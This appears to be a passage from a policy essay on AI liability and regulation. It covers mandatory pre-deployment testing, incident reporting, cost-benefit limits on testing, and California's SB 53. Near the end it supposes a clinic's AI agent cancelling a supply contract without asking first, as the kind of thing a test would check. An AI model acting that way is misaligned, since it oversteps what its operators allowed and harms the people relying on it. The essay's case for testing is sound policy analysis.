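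In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but says this is no reason to reject regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who told Sacks that relying on liability assumes someone can pass new AI laws or work out how to apply existing ones. Marcus is right that liability and regulation can work together, but he goes too far when he calls liability pointless without the right regulation, because negligence law could already compensate the kidney patient.

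The administration has also tried to change how companies behave before anyone sues. In October 2026, according to Stanciuc, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. But telling companies to report incidents does not establish which tests they should run beforehand.

Mandatory testing would stop companies from avoiding bad news by not looking for it. It would also address Polinsky and Shavell's worry that companies would respond to a disclosure rule by testing less, because companies couldn't cancel required tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt regulators know enough to do that.

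Requiring every agent to pass the same demanding test would be wasteful. If an agent that books appointments for hairdressers has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $100,000 of harm, the expected loss is $10,000, which would not justify a $2 million test. A better rule would require a basic test from everyone and rely on liability to give companies with more dangerous products a reason to do more. Companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause would need insurance or a stricter testing requirement, because the threat of damages has little effect on them.

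Regulators, like courts, can discourage testing if they impose new obligations only on companies whose own tests find a problem. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws did this by not requiring companies to assess the harm they might cause and by imposing additional regulation on those that did. A testing rule should therefore apply to every company that sells the same kind of agent.

Testing should also cover ordinary injuries. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A useful test for a clinic's AI agent would be much smaller in scale, such as using a dummy account to check whether the agent asks before cancelling a supply contract.
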